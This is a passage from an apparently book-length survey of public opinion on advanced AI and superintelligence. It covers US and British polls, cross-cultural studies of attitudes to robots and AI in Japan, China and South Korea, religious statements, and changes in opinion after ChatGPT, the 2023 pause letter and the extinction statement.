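| On balance bad | 22% |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 12% |
| Don't know | 18% |

In total, 34% expected harm and 27% expected benefit, so neither side had a majority. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3.4 points in a random sample of this size, so the lead for harm is probably real. The 12% includes only people who expected the worst outcome. Ruth, the invented nurse who gave extinction a one-in-ten chance and great benefits a nine-in-ten chance, would most likely have chosen one of the good outcomes, and her fear would not appear in the table.

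More people nevertheless supported developing HLMI (31%) than opposed it (27%), while 29% were neutral and 12% didn't know. This lead is barely larger than chance would explain. Some people may accept a technology they expect to be mildly harmful, perhaps because it would also be useful. The order of the questions may matter too, since respondents said whether they supported HLMI before they saw "possibly human extinction" among the answers to the next question. Support for developing AI in general was stronger, with 41% in favor and 22% opposed.

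Support for HLMI differed a good deal between groups:

| Group | Supported developing HLMI |
|---|---|
| Household income over $100,000 | 47% |
| Household income under $30,000 | 24% |
| Computer science or programming experience | 45% |
| No such experience | 23% |
| Men | 39% |
| Women | 25% |

Each of these differences remained when Zhang and Dafoe took the others into account. They suggest that people whose jobs are easier to automate are less enthusiastic about AI in general, which might also explain the differences here. The gap between men and women counts against the suggestion by critics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker that fear of advanced AI was mainly a male preoccupation.

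The public also expected HLMI soon. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of existing by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. The 2028 figure is less precise than it looks. About 13% of people said they didn't know, and Zhang and Dafoe replaced those answers with the average, 54%, which appears to be how the median also came to be 54%. Among those who did give an answer, the middle person chose the range from 40% to 60%, which may mean little more than "maybe". Even so, when Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using AI Impacts' method, they got an even chance of HLMI by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers AI Impacts had surveyed in 2016. The researchers were given a stricter definition of HLMI, but they have since moved their date towards the public's.

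People who expected HLMI within a decade were not necessarily worried about it. At the start of the survey, each respondent rated five of fifteen global risks. On average, they gave harmful consequences of AI a 45% chance of happening within ten years, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest of the fifteen. They rated only the effects of climate change as less severe.

### Four hopes and their fears

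In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked people in Britain about eight specific visions of the future. A single question about whether AI is good or bad cannot show what people imagine when they answer it. The researchers invited all 20,000-plus members of a market-research panel and weighted the 1,078 responses to match the population. The 85% who had heard of AI went on to the main questions.

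Cave and Dihal had argued earlier that English-language stories about AI contain four hopes, each with a fear attached, because whatever fulfils the hope also makes the fear possible. Medicine that lets people live forever may change them until they are no longer human. Machines that do all the work leave people with nothing to do, and a perfect artificial friend may make real friends seem like too much trouble. Weapons clever enough to protect their owners may also be clever enough to turn on them. The respondents saw the eight statements separately, in random order:

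| Hope or fear | What AI might do | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality (hope) | Let us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | Make us more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease (hope) | Do more everyday tasks for us | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence (fear) | Replace the need for humans | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
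| Gratification (hope) | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation (fear) | Make us prefer AI to people | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance (hope) | Strengthen our military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising (fear) | Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Respondents rated each statement from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The table counts ratings of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited, and leaves out ratings of 4 to 7. Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Cave and colleagues' statement about the perfect friend sounds wholly pleasant, but nearly three times as many people were concerned as excited, perhaps because they thought it might lead to alienation.

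The uprising statement is the closest to superintelligence. It was the third best known, and 30% thought it likely to come true, while 16% thought it unlikely. It still worried fewer people than the obsolescence statement did, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the obsolescence statement mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs, which Cave and colleagues admit was an oversight.

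About 62% of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops. Some blamed their age, governments or big companies, while others thought nobody could stop it. One wrote, "that shit's out of the bottle now". Vinge had made roughly the same point at a NASA symposium in 1993.

### Do films cause the fear?

People who warned about AI often used films to explain the danger. Hawking and his co-authors began their article with *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*, Musk said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" by comparison. In *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014), AFP told readers to think of the *Terminator* films. Fast and Horvitz defined "loss of control" by referring to Skynet, the system that attacks humanity in those films.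 Conitzer reports that AI researchers were tired of seeing a picture from *The Terminator* beside every other article about their work.

This shows that films gave people a shared vocabulary, but not that they frightened anybody. When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI to a friend, only 14 of the 622 who answered mentioned fiction, though people don't always remember where they got an idea. Six of the 14 named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. A quarter of the answers mentioned robots, which Cave and colleagues put down partly to films, where AI usually has a body.

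Two comparisons give some reason to doubt that films were the main cause of the fear. If they were, the people who knew the story best should be the most afraid. In the British survey, 48% of men and 39% of women had heard that computers might become more powerful than us, yet in the Monmouth poll, 20% of American women and 12% of American men were very worried about a threat to the human race. And in The New York Times, AI was most strongly associated with science fiction in the early 1990s, well before worry about losing control rose. Neither comparison is decisive, since men and women differ in many other ways and a film can affect people years later. A proper test would be to show a film to a random half of a sample and compare the two halves' answers.

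Films may have more influence on which danger people picture. The machines in *The Terminator* hate humanity. Dafoe and Russell wrote that the real risk comes from giving a poorly chosen objective, perhaps irreversibly, to a system more intelligent than the people who chose it, and that the system need not be malicious. A respondent who answered "extremely bad" in 2018 could have had either danger in mind.

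## How countries, cultures and religions differ

The popular story that people in East Asia welcome intelligent machines and people in the West fear them is partly true. Its examples include Astro Boy, a Japanese robot child who fights crime, and America's Terminator. Writers have attributed the difference to Shinto, Genesis, comics and other influences, often without checking how large it is. South Koreans seem less worried about AI than Americans, and the Chinese do too, though the evidence for China is weaker. But Japanese opinion closely resembles German opinion, and nearly all the evidence concerns robots and everyday AI, which people can like without wanting a machine that surpasses them.

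### Japan's supposed love of robots

In the 2000s a few researchers tested the story with questionnaires. *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) compared 53 Japanese, 24 Dutch and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands, most of them students. It concluded that the Japanese were significantly more concerned than the others about what robots might do to society.

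A larger study followed. For Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people’s culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, 467 people from seven countries rated 14 statements from 1 to 5. One was "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions". Higher averages mean more negative attitudes:

| Country | Interacting with robots | Robots' influence on society | Robots and emotions |
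|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| United Kingdom | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Mexico | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

Americans were the least negative on the first two measures. The Japanese were the most negative about emotional robots, but only their difference from the Germans was statistically significant. Bartneck and colleagues' figures hardly support their repeated claim that the Japanese were concerned about robots' impact on society, since the Japanese were significantly less negative than the Germans on that measure.

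The samples were also unusual, because about half of the participants came from online forums for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. These fans were more positive than the other participants. They made up about 60% of the Japanese and American samples but only 38% of the German one, so the national averages partly reflect the share of Aibo fans in each sample. The Mexican result comes from only 21 people.

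For *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (2008), MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho emailed random samples of academics at Indiana University and Osaka University instead of recruiting from fan forums. The 479 American and 237 Japanese participants answered direct questions and did two timed sorting tasks. In one, they used two keys to sort silhouettes of robots and humans along with pleasant and unpleasant words. Someone who sorts faster when robots share a key with unpleasant words presumably associates the two. The other task used pictures of weapons and harmless objects instead of words.

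The Japanese academics had far more experience of robots than the Americans and said they felt slightly warmer towards robots, but both groups clearly preferred people. Among men, the average preference was −1.76 in Japan and −2.23 in the United States, on a seven-point scale where negative numbers favour people. The sorting task with pleasant words showed no difference between the countries. Both groups also associated weapons more with robots than with humans, the Americans somewhat more strongly.

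Both groups, however, said when asked directly that people were more threatening than robots. MacDorman and colleagues suggest that the academics knew that robots, unlike people, can be controlled. If so, we can infer little from their answers about how they would regard a superintelligence, which might not be controllable.

Newer research has found a similar gap between what people say about robots and how they respond in timed sorting tests. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) compared 669 Japanese and Dutch people. The Japanese participants described themselves as more positive about robots, but the timed tests found no such difference. They may have been repeating a flattering idea of their country as robot-friendly. Or they may have meant what they said, because a timed test picks up associations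 that people absorb from films and news without believing them.

### What the newest polls found

In the first half of 2025, Pew Research Center put its question about excitement and concern over AI in daily life to people in 25 countries. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report that 34% were more concerned in the median country, against 16% more excited. The fuller tables from Pew Research Center (2025) include the share who trust their own country to regulate AI effectively:

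| Country | More excited | More concerned | Equally both | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 22% | 16% | 61% | 55% |
| India | 16% | 19% | 39% | 89% |
| Israel | 29% | 21% | 34% | 72% |
| Nigeria | 20% | 24% | 36% | 46% |
| Japan | 16% | 28% | 55% | 41% |
| Germany | 17% | 29% | 53% | 70% |
| United Kingdom | 13% | 39% | 46% | 57% |
| Brazil | 10% | 48% | 37% | 36% |
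| United States | 10% | 50% | 38% | 44% |

South Korea and Israel were the only countries surveyed where more people were excited than concerned. Results in Japan and Germany were nearly the same. Any gap between East and West is mainly between South Korea and the English-speaking countries, since Canadians and Australians were about as concerned as Americans. The Indian figures require caution because 26% of Indians surveyed did not answer the question and 35% had never heard of AI.

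Pew did not survey China, and the Chinese figures come mostly from online polls by companies. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), by the public relations firm Edelman, found that 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in the United Kingdom and 32% in the United States. Edelman also asked how people felt about AI's growing use. In China 54% embraced it and 10% rejected it, while in the United States 17% embraced it and 49% rejected it. About a third of the Chinese respondents must therefore have trusted AI without embracing its growing use.

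Excitement and worry are often high in the same survey. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, an average of 52% of respondents across 30 countries said that products and services using AI excited them, and 53% said that such products and services made them nervous. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose in many of the countries that Ipsos surveys, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The subject has also become more prominent. In a June 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British firm Public First, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, which placed it ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026).

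All of these questions concern AI in general, so favorable answers don't show approval of superintelligence. A shopkeeper in Seoul might answer favorably because she likes her translation app.

### Who is online, and who picks the middle

Brazil's results show why simple rankings of countries can be misleading. In Edelman's poll, 67% of Brazilians trusted AI, and more embraced it than rejected it. In Pew's, Brazilians were among the most concerned in the world. The two polls asked different questions and reached different people. Edelman surveyed Brazilians online, while Pew interviewed them face to face and so reached people who rarely use the internet. Three in ten of Pew's Brazilian respondents had heard nothing about AI.

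People who spend more time online tend to like AI more. In Greece, Poushter and colleagues found that 20% of those who use the internet almost constantly were mainly concerned about AI, against 52% of those who use it less. An online poll would therefore make a country look more favourable to AI than it is, and the distortion should be larger where fewer people are online. This could explain some of the enthusiasm that online polls find in poorer countries, though it doesn't explain the result in South Korea, where nearly everyone is online and Pew interviewed people by phone.

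Countries may also differ in what psychologists call response styles, such as tending to agree with the interviewer or favouring the ends or the middle of a scale. Several studies have found that East Asians choose the middle more often than Americans do. In Pew's survey, South Korea and Japan had the two highest shares of people who were equally excited and concerned. One way to allow for this is to count only people who took a side. Among them, 58% of South Koreans were more excited than concerned, compared with about 37% in both Japan and Germany and 17% in the United States. South Koreans still look unusually favourable, and the Japanese still look similar to Germans. The method is imperfect because many of the people it excludes really are both excited and concerned.

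The Chinese figures may reflect a habit of giving high ratings. Edelman counts anyone who chooses one of the top four points on a nine-point scale as trusting. On that measure, 83% of Chinese respondents also trusted chief executives to tell the truth about generative AI, compared with 27% of Americans, which makes the 87% who trust AI less remarkable. People in China may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Edelman asked respondents in the other four countries, but not in China, whether they trusted government leaders on the subject.

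Other Chinese results show less enthusiasm. *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, from ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, warns against sweeping claims of an enthusiasm gap. It cites the 2019 World Risk Poll, in which 20% of Chinese respondents answered "don't know" about AI, and another survey in which only 17% of Chinese people supported private companies' use of facial recognition, compared with 30% of Americans. Gallup is using its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries, to check whether its definition of AI produces comparable answers across them.

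### Spirits, Genesis and comics

Religion is the most popular explanation for the supposed difference between East and West, and MacDorman and colleagues set out several versions. In Shinto, Japan's oldest religion, spirits can live in stones and trees, so perhaps they can live in a robot too. Buddhists deny that anyone has a permanent soul, so lacking one does less to set a machine apart from people. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that robots could realise their Buddha-nature. Makoto Nishimura, who built a robot in Japan in the 1920s, thought that if humans are nature's children, artificial humans must be nature's grandchildren. In Genesis, God makes man in his own image, so building a humanlike machine might seem to usurp God's role. An Arab journalist once called the creation of robots a "God-crushing act".

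The historian Bruce Mazlish argued that Western pride had depended on four beliefs: that the Earth was the centre of the universe, that God had created humans specially, that the mind was rational and in control of itself, and that minds worked on different principles from machines. In his account, Copernicus, Darwin and Freud undermined the first three, and the computer undermined the fourth. MacDorman and colleagues argue that Japanese tradition never contained these beliefs, so an android would damage a Japanese person's sense of self less than a Westerner's.

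The argument is attractive, but it is difficult to find anyone whose opinion it explains. Japanese researchers told MacDorman and colleagues that Shinto was one reason Japan accepts robots, yet none said they believed in spirits themselves. The theory is hard to test because a tradition can influence people who no longer believe in it.

Pew's figures allow a rough check. If the Genesis story made people fear intelligent machines, countries where most people are Jewish, Christian or Muslim should be the most worried. Some are, including Italy and Greece. But Israel had the largest share of excited people of the 25 countries, and Nigeria, where nearly everyone is Christian or Muslim, was less concerned than Japan. South Korea, the least concerned of all, has more Christians than Buddhists. National averages don't show what individual believers think, and Israel's large technology industry may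 matter more than scripture, but the figures still count against the theory.

Explanations from philosophy have the same weakness. In *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal on how different countries picture intelligent machines, Bing Song argues that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thinkers did not put humans at the top of the world and regarded constant change as normal. On this view, Chinese people steeped in these traditions would find a superintelligence less of an affront. That may be true of philosophers, but showing that it is true of the Chinese public would take a survey of both their philosophical beliefs and their attitudes to superintelligence.

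Stories may also help explain the differences between countries. Bartneck and colleagues observe that both people and robots can be good or evil in Japanese comics, where a good robot may fight a human villain or a bad robot. Some Japanese robotics professors told MacDorman and colleagues that such heroes had drawn them to the field as children, though other researchers doubted it. Even the cheerful stories are ambivalent about robots, as when Astro Boy's maker builds him to replace a son and then rejects him.

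Religion and old stories also change too slowly to explain recent shifts in opinion. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center.

### Wanting control or connection

There is better evidence for a psychological theory. Many European Americans see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings, while many Chinese people see themselves as connected to their surroundings and open to their influence. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) reasoned that the first group would want to control AI and the second would want to connect with it.

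In a pilot study they showed people seven pictures with arrows running between a person and the environment, and asked which showed the ideal relationship. Chinese respondents chose pictures in which the environment had more influence on the person. For the main study, 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people each read about an imagined future AI, for example one that ran a home or protected wildlife. They rated how important control and connection were, from 1 to 5, and chose between nine pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI:

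| What people wanted | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control over AI (average) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection with AI (average) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Ideal AI has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Ideal AI has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Ideal AI deals with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

The last row is more relevant to the singularity than anything in the large polls. About half of the Chinese respondents preferred an AI that sets the terms of its dealings with people. But they were imagining a wildlife monitor or a household manager, and they still rated human control as important. I. J. Good and his successors worried about something different, a machine that people couldn't overrule.

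The African American results fell between the European American and Chinese ones on most measures, as Ge and colleagues had predicted. Since the two American groups share a country and a language, the pattern isn't just a difference between American and Chinese survey companies. Ge and colleagues measured people's ideas of the self in the pilot study and their wishes for AI in the main one, with separate samples, so they couldn't check whether the individuals who felt most connected to their surroundings were the ones who wanted an autonomous AI. The Chinese sample was also younger, richer and 70% male. The differences remained after they allowed for age, sex, income and familiarity with AI, but samples of about a hundred volunteers can't represent China.

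### Money and trust

People may also welcome AI because they expect to gain from it. Ipsos found that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those where most people thought it would help the economy. That expectation may cause the excitement, or general optimism may explain both.

Edelman's poll asked respondents whether people like them were more likely to see real advantages from generative AI or to be left behind. Among the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents, 36% expected to be left behind, compared with 47% among the richest quarter of Americans. Wealth alone therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two countries. A Chinese worker whose family has grown much richer within one lifetime has some reason to expect the next technology to help too, while many Americans haven't had that experience.

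Poushter and colleagues found that people in richer countries had heard more about AI, but national income by itself explains little about how concerned people were. Brazilians were about as worried as Americans, though Brazil is much poorer. South Korea and Italy have fairly similar incomes, yet 16% of South Koreans and 50% of Italians were mainly concerned.

Trust in government explains the differences somewhat better. In 19 of Pew's 25 countries, people who were excited about AI were more likely than concerned people to trust their country to regulate it. The pattern also holds loosely between countries, where the correlation between trust in a country's own regulation and its share of concerned people is about −0.5, so trust accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation. Greece has the least trust and high concern, while India has the most trust and low concern. It would be reasonable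 to worry less about a powerful technology if you thought someone competent was in charge of it.

There are large exceptions. Australians trust their country to regulate AI but are among the most concerned about it, while the Japanese have little trust and only moderate concern. General trust in institutions doesn't explain the differences either. On the index in Edelman (2026), which covers trust in business, government, media and non-profits, South Korea scores 46 and the United States 47, although Americans were three times as likely as South Koreans to be mainly concerned about AI. China scores 80, which fits its public's enthusiasm for AI but could also reflect a tendency among Chinese respondents to give high ratings.

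### AlphaGo and the word "singularity" in East Asia

In March 2016, in Seoul, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Go is an old and admired board game in Korea, China and Japan, and many experts had thought computers were years from beating a top player. It was the first time millions of viewers had seen a machine surpass people at something they respected.

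Officials reacted by trying to catch up. Within days the South Korean government said it would invest a trillion won in AI over five years, and President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have had the shock before it was too late. In 2017, two months after AlphaGo also beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Neither government treated AlphaGo's victories as a warning that machines might escape human control. When Lee retired in 2019, he said that even if he became the best player, there was an entity that nobody could defeat.

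In Japan, Masayoshi Son, the wealthy founder of the investment company SoftBank, publicly supported the idea of the singularity. In 2017 he predicted that a single computer chip would have an IQ of 10,000 within thirty years, and he expected superintelligence to be a partner to humanity if people used it in the right spirit. Japanese writers had also adopted Kurzweil's date, but they gave it a gloomier name, the "2045 problem". These examples don't show what ordinary Japanese or Korean people thought, and they may have been no more interested in the singularity than Americans were when it appeared on the cover of Time.

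### Asking about superintelligence outside the West

Zeng and Sun (2023) surveyed people in China about strong AI for *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*. "Strong AI" usually means a machine with the general abilities of a human mind, which is a lower threshold than superintelligence. The title separates the question of whether people can build such a machine from whether they should. Zeng's institute also surveyed Chinese opinion on the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the largest AI systems. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) notes that some Chinese professionals had signed the letter.

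Students at elite Chinese universities answered similar questions in *Survey*, a study of how they feel about the risks of AI. Eighty percent agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society, and 7.5% thought the harms could outweigh the benefits. Yet 85% wanted the government to regulate AI. The version published by the Jamestown Foundation gives this last figure as 31%, apparently because the "85." was dropped from "85.31". One would expect this combination of optimism and strong support for regulation from people who trust their government to regulate AI well.

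*Survey* reports that 49% of the Chinese students worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, compared with 72% of adults in the American poll from which the researchers borrowed the question. Students at top universities probably think about AI more than the average American does, so this doesn't show that China is more worried than the United States. The students leaned against a worldwide pause of six months or more, but their answers suggest that people in China can be optimistic about AI and still worry about it.

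### What religious bodies say about superhuman machines

Kurzweil's critics compared the singularity to a religion. Religious bodies themselves have mostly written about more immediate uses of AI, but a few have considered machines that surpass people.

In January 2025 the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It acknowledges that some people expect superintelligence, and that some fear it would eclipse the human person while others welcome the change, but it doesn't predict the outcome. It mainly argues that AI performs tasks, whereas human intelligence belongs to a living person with a body, relationships and an openness to truth and to God. The note warns that people might turn to AI for the meaning they should seek from God, which it regards as idolatry, and might end up enslaved to their own creation. Pope Leo XIV, elected that May, gave AI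 as one reason for his choice of name. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* contrasts his concern for human dignity with Elon Musk's promise of a future in which work is optional and a superintelligence makes every meaningful decision.

American evangelicals had reached a similar position earlier. In 2019, the Southern Baptists' public policy arm released a statement of principles predicting that AI would far surpass many human abilities but denying that any machine could ever have the same worth or dignity as a human being.

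These documents suggest that a superhuman machine need not undermine a Christian's sense of self. If people matter because God made them and loves them, they matter just as much when a machine is more intelligent. The threat is greater for those who think humans matter because they are the most intelligent beings, a view more common among technologists than among bishops. But the documents contain little about the danger that worried Good and Vinge, since a machine could kill everyone whether or not it has dignity.

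Buddhist temples in Japan have been more welcoming to machines. One in Chiba has held funerals for hundreds of broken Aibo robot dogs, and in 2019 a temple in Kyoto introduced an android that preaches sermons. Both fit the theory that Buddhism is accepting of robots, but holding a funeral for a robot dog doesn't require an opinion about superintelligence. In 2024, Buddhist, Hindu and other religious leaders met in Hiroshima to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a Vatican-backed pledge. They endorsed principles such as transparency and fairness, which apply to the AI that already exists.

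Church statements come from theologians and officials, and church members may not have read them. Pollsters rarely ask believers about superintelligence. Catholics in Pew's survey lived in countries where attitudes to AI differed. In Poland, 37% of all adults were mainly concerned about AI, compared with half in Italy.

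## 2022 to 2024: opinion after ChatGPT

On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could hold a conversation and write essays on request. When Monmouth University polled Americans two months later, 60% had heard of ChatGPT or similar products, according to AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety*. Earlier polls had mostly asked people about machines they had to imagine, but now anyone could try one for free. In the spring of 2023, well-known researchers and company heads warned in two public statements that AI might escape human control or cause human extinction. Americans became much more concerned about AI around this time, though it is hard to tell which of these events caused the change.

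### Pew's question from 2021 to 2026

The best record of the change is Pew's question about excitement and concern over AI in daily life. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the full series for American adults:

| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
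| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

In 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained that they learn tasks that people typically do, such as recognizing speech. The switch to new wording may have hidden a small change in opinion between 2021 and 2022. But it can't explain the 14-point rise between December 2022 and August 2023, because Pew used the same words in both surveys. Chance can't explain a rise that large either, because 11,201 people took the August 2023 survey.

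The timing suggests that something in those months changed people's minds, but it does not show what. ChatGPT had been out for about two weeks when the December survey began, so the 38% is not strictly a pre-release figure. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, both public warnings appeared, and newspapers ran months of stories about cheating students, fake images and threatened jobs. Almost all Americans must have encountered some of this, so there is no unaffected group to compare with the rest.

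Greater awareness of AI doesn't explain the rise by itself. In Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, the share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose by 7 points to 33%. They were less concerned than people who had heard a little, so this change alone should have lowered concern slightly. Instead, concern rose from 31% to 47% among those who had heard a lot and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little. Newcomers to each group may explain some of that increase, but people probably heard less reassuring things about AI in 2023 than they had before.

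AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the group updated until January 2024, includes two YouGov polls about AI that generates text. The share who thought it was good for society rose from 13% in January 2023 to 19% in May, and the share who thought it was bad hardly changed. People therefore seem to have become slightly more favorable toward text-generating AI while becoming more concerned about AI in general. Fear for humanity's survival had begun to rise earlier. In January 2023, before either public warning, 55% told Monmouth they were worried that AI could threaten the human race, compared with 44% in 2015.

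The national figure has barely changed since August 2023 because age groups have moved in opposite directions. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that between 2023 and 2026 the "more concerned" share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Expected job losses may partly explain the rise among younger adults. In 2026, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 61% two years earlier. Adults overall don't seem to have become less concerned as chatbot use has grown. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 33% of adults had used a chatbot in 2024 and 49% used one in February 2026, though the question changed slightly in between.

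### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to make them stop if they did not. It asked whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". A week later, Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total eventually passed 31,000. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, also signed.

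YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about the proposal at the start of April. The question mentioned the letter and its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development was supported by 69% and opposed by 13%. A second poll of 1,000 citizens a few days later used three wordings, one of which included the critics' case, and found support between 57% and 61%. Support was still 56% in June and 58% in August. A pause was easy to support, since most respondents could not see anything they would lose from it.

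In both April polls, 46% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov also asked respondents in the second poll about eight other possible causes, and AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. Adults under 30 were the most concerned about extinction from AI, at 60%, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Pew found the opposite pattern that summer when it asked about AI in daily life, with 61% of the oldest group and 42% of the youngest more concerned than excited. An older person might dislike talking to a machine at the bank without fearing that AI will cause human extinction.

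The two kinds of concern also moved in opposite directions. When YouGov asked about extinction again in March 2024, 39% were concerned, and the fall was somewhat larger than chance would explain. But the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society had risen to 42%, from 35% in June 2023. We therefore can't infer from Pew's steady figures whether fear of superintelligence was also steady.

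### Optimists who wanted a pause

On April 14, 2023, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked the same people several of these questions. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports the answers of 2,444 adults recruited through Prolific, who knew beforehand only that the survey was about "current attitudes". They were not a probability sample, so Elsey and Moss estimated how answers varied with traits such as age, education and party, then calculated how a population with America's mix of those traits would answer.

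| Question | Estimated answers of American adults |
|---|---|
| Support a pause on some AI research? | 51% support, 25% oppose, 20% neutral |
| Will AI do more good or more harm? | 48% more good, 31% more harm, 19% an even balance |
| Will AI eventually be more intelligent than people? | 67% at least moderately likely |
| Will AI cause human extinction within 50 years? | 22% at least moderately likely |
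| What is most likely to cause human extinction? | 42% nuclear war, 8% a pandemic, 4% AI |
| How much do you worry about AI in daily life? | 72% only a little or not at all |

These people supported a six-month pause on a technology that they liked and didn't much fear. Like Ruth, the invented nurse, they could expect mostly good from it and still want to go slowly. The pause would delay the benefits by only six months, and people who expect greater benefits have more to lose if a careless company causes a disaster first.

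The 4% is low partly because people could name only one cause. Someone who gave nuclear war a 12% chance of ending humanity and AI a 10% chance would answer "nuclear war", and the results would not show their concern about AI. In the same poll, 22% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, so at least 18% held that view but named another cause as the likeliest.

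It is less certain how many people both wanted a pause and expected more good than harm. The two shares add up to 99%, so the groups could have been entirely separate only if almost everyone who was not an optimist supported the pause, which is hard to believe. But Elsey and Moss found that optimists were especially likely to oppose it, so the overlap may be smaller than the headline figures suggest.

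The 48% is also far above the 9% who told Monmouth in January that AI would do more good than harm. Opinion surely didn't shift that much in under three months. Monmouth's phrase about computers thinking for themselves may have made people imagine more frightening machines, and Elsey and Moss offered more degrees of good and harm to choose from.

Rethink Priorities paid for its own poll, and AI Impacts warns that the organization may have an agenda and publish only the results that suit it. Such selective publication is less likely here because the poll found low levels of worry, which a group campaigning about extinction would have little reason to publicize.

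### The extinction statement

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning.

Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 adults on June 2 and 3 and estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. YouGov found 55% agreeing and 18% disagreeing on June 5. Agreement may not mean much in practice, because the statement doesn't propose any particular law or expense. Rethink Priorities also repeated its April question about daily worry. The share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%, and the share who didn't worry at all fell from 27% to 24%. The statement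 evidently didn't cause a panic, though a few days may be too short for the news to affect how much people worry.

Respondents to the same poll also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, the median 15%, and the most common answer about 1%. A minority with very high estimates pulled up the average, making it a poor summary of what Americans believed.

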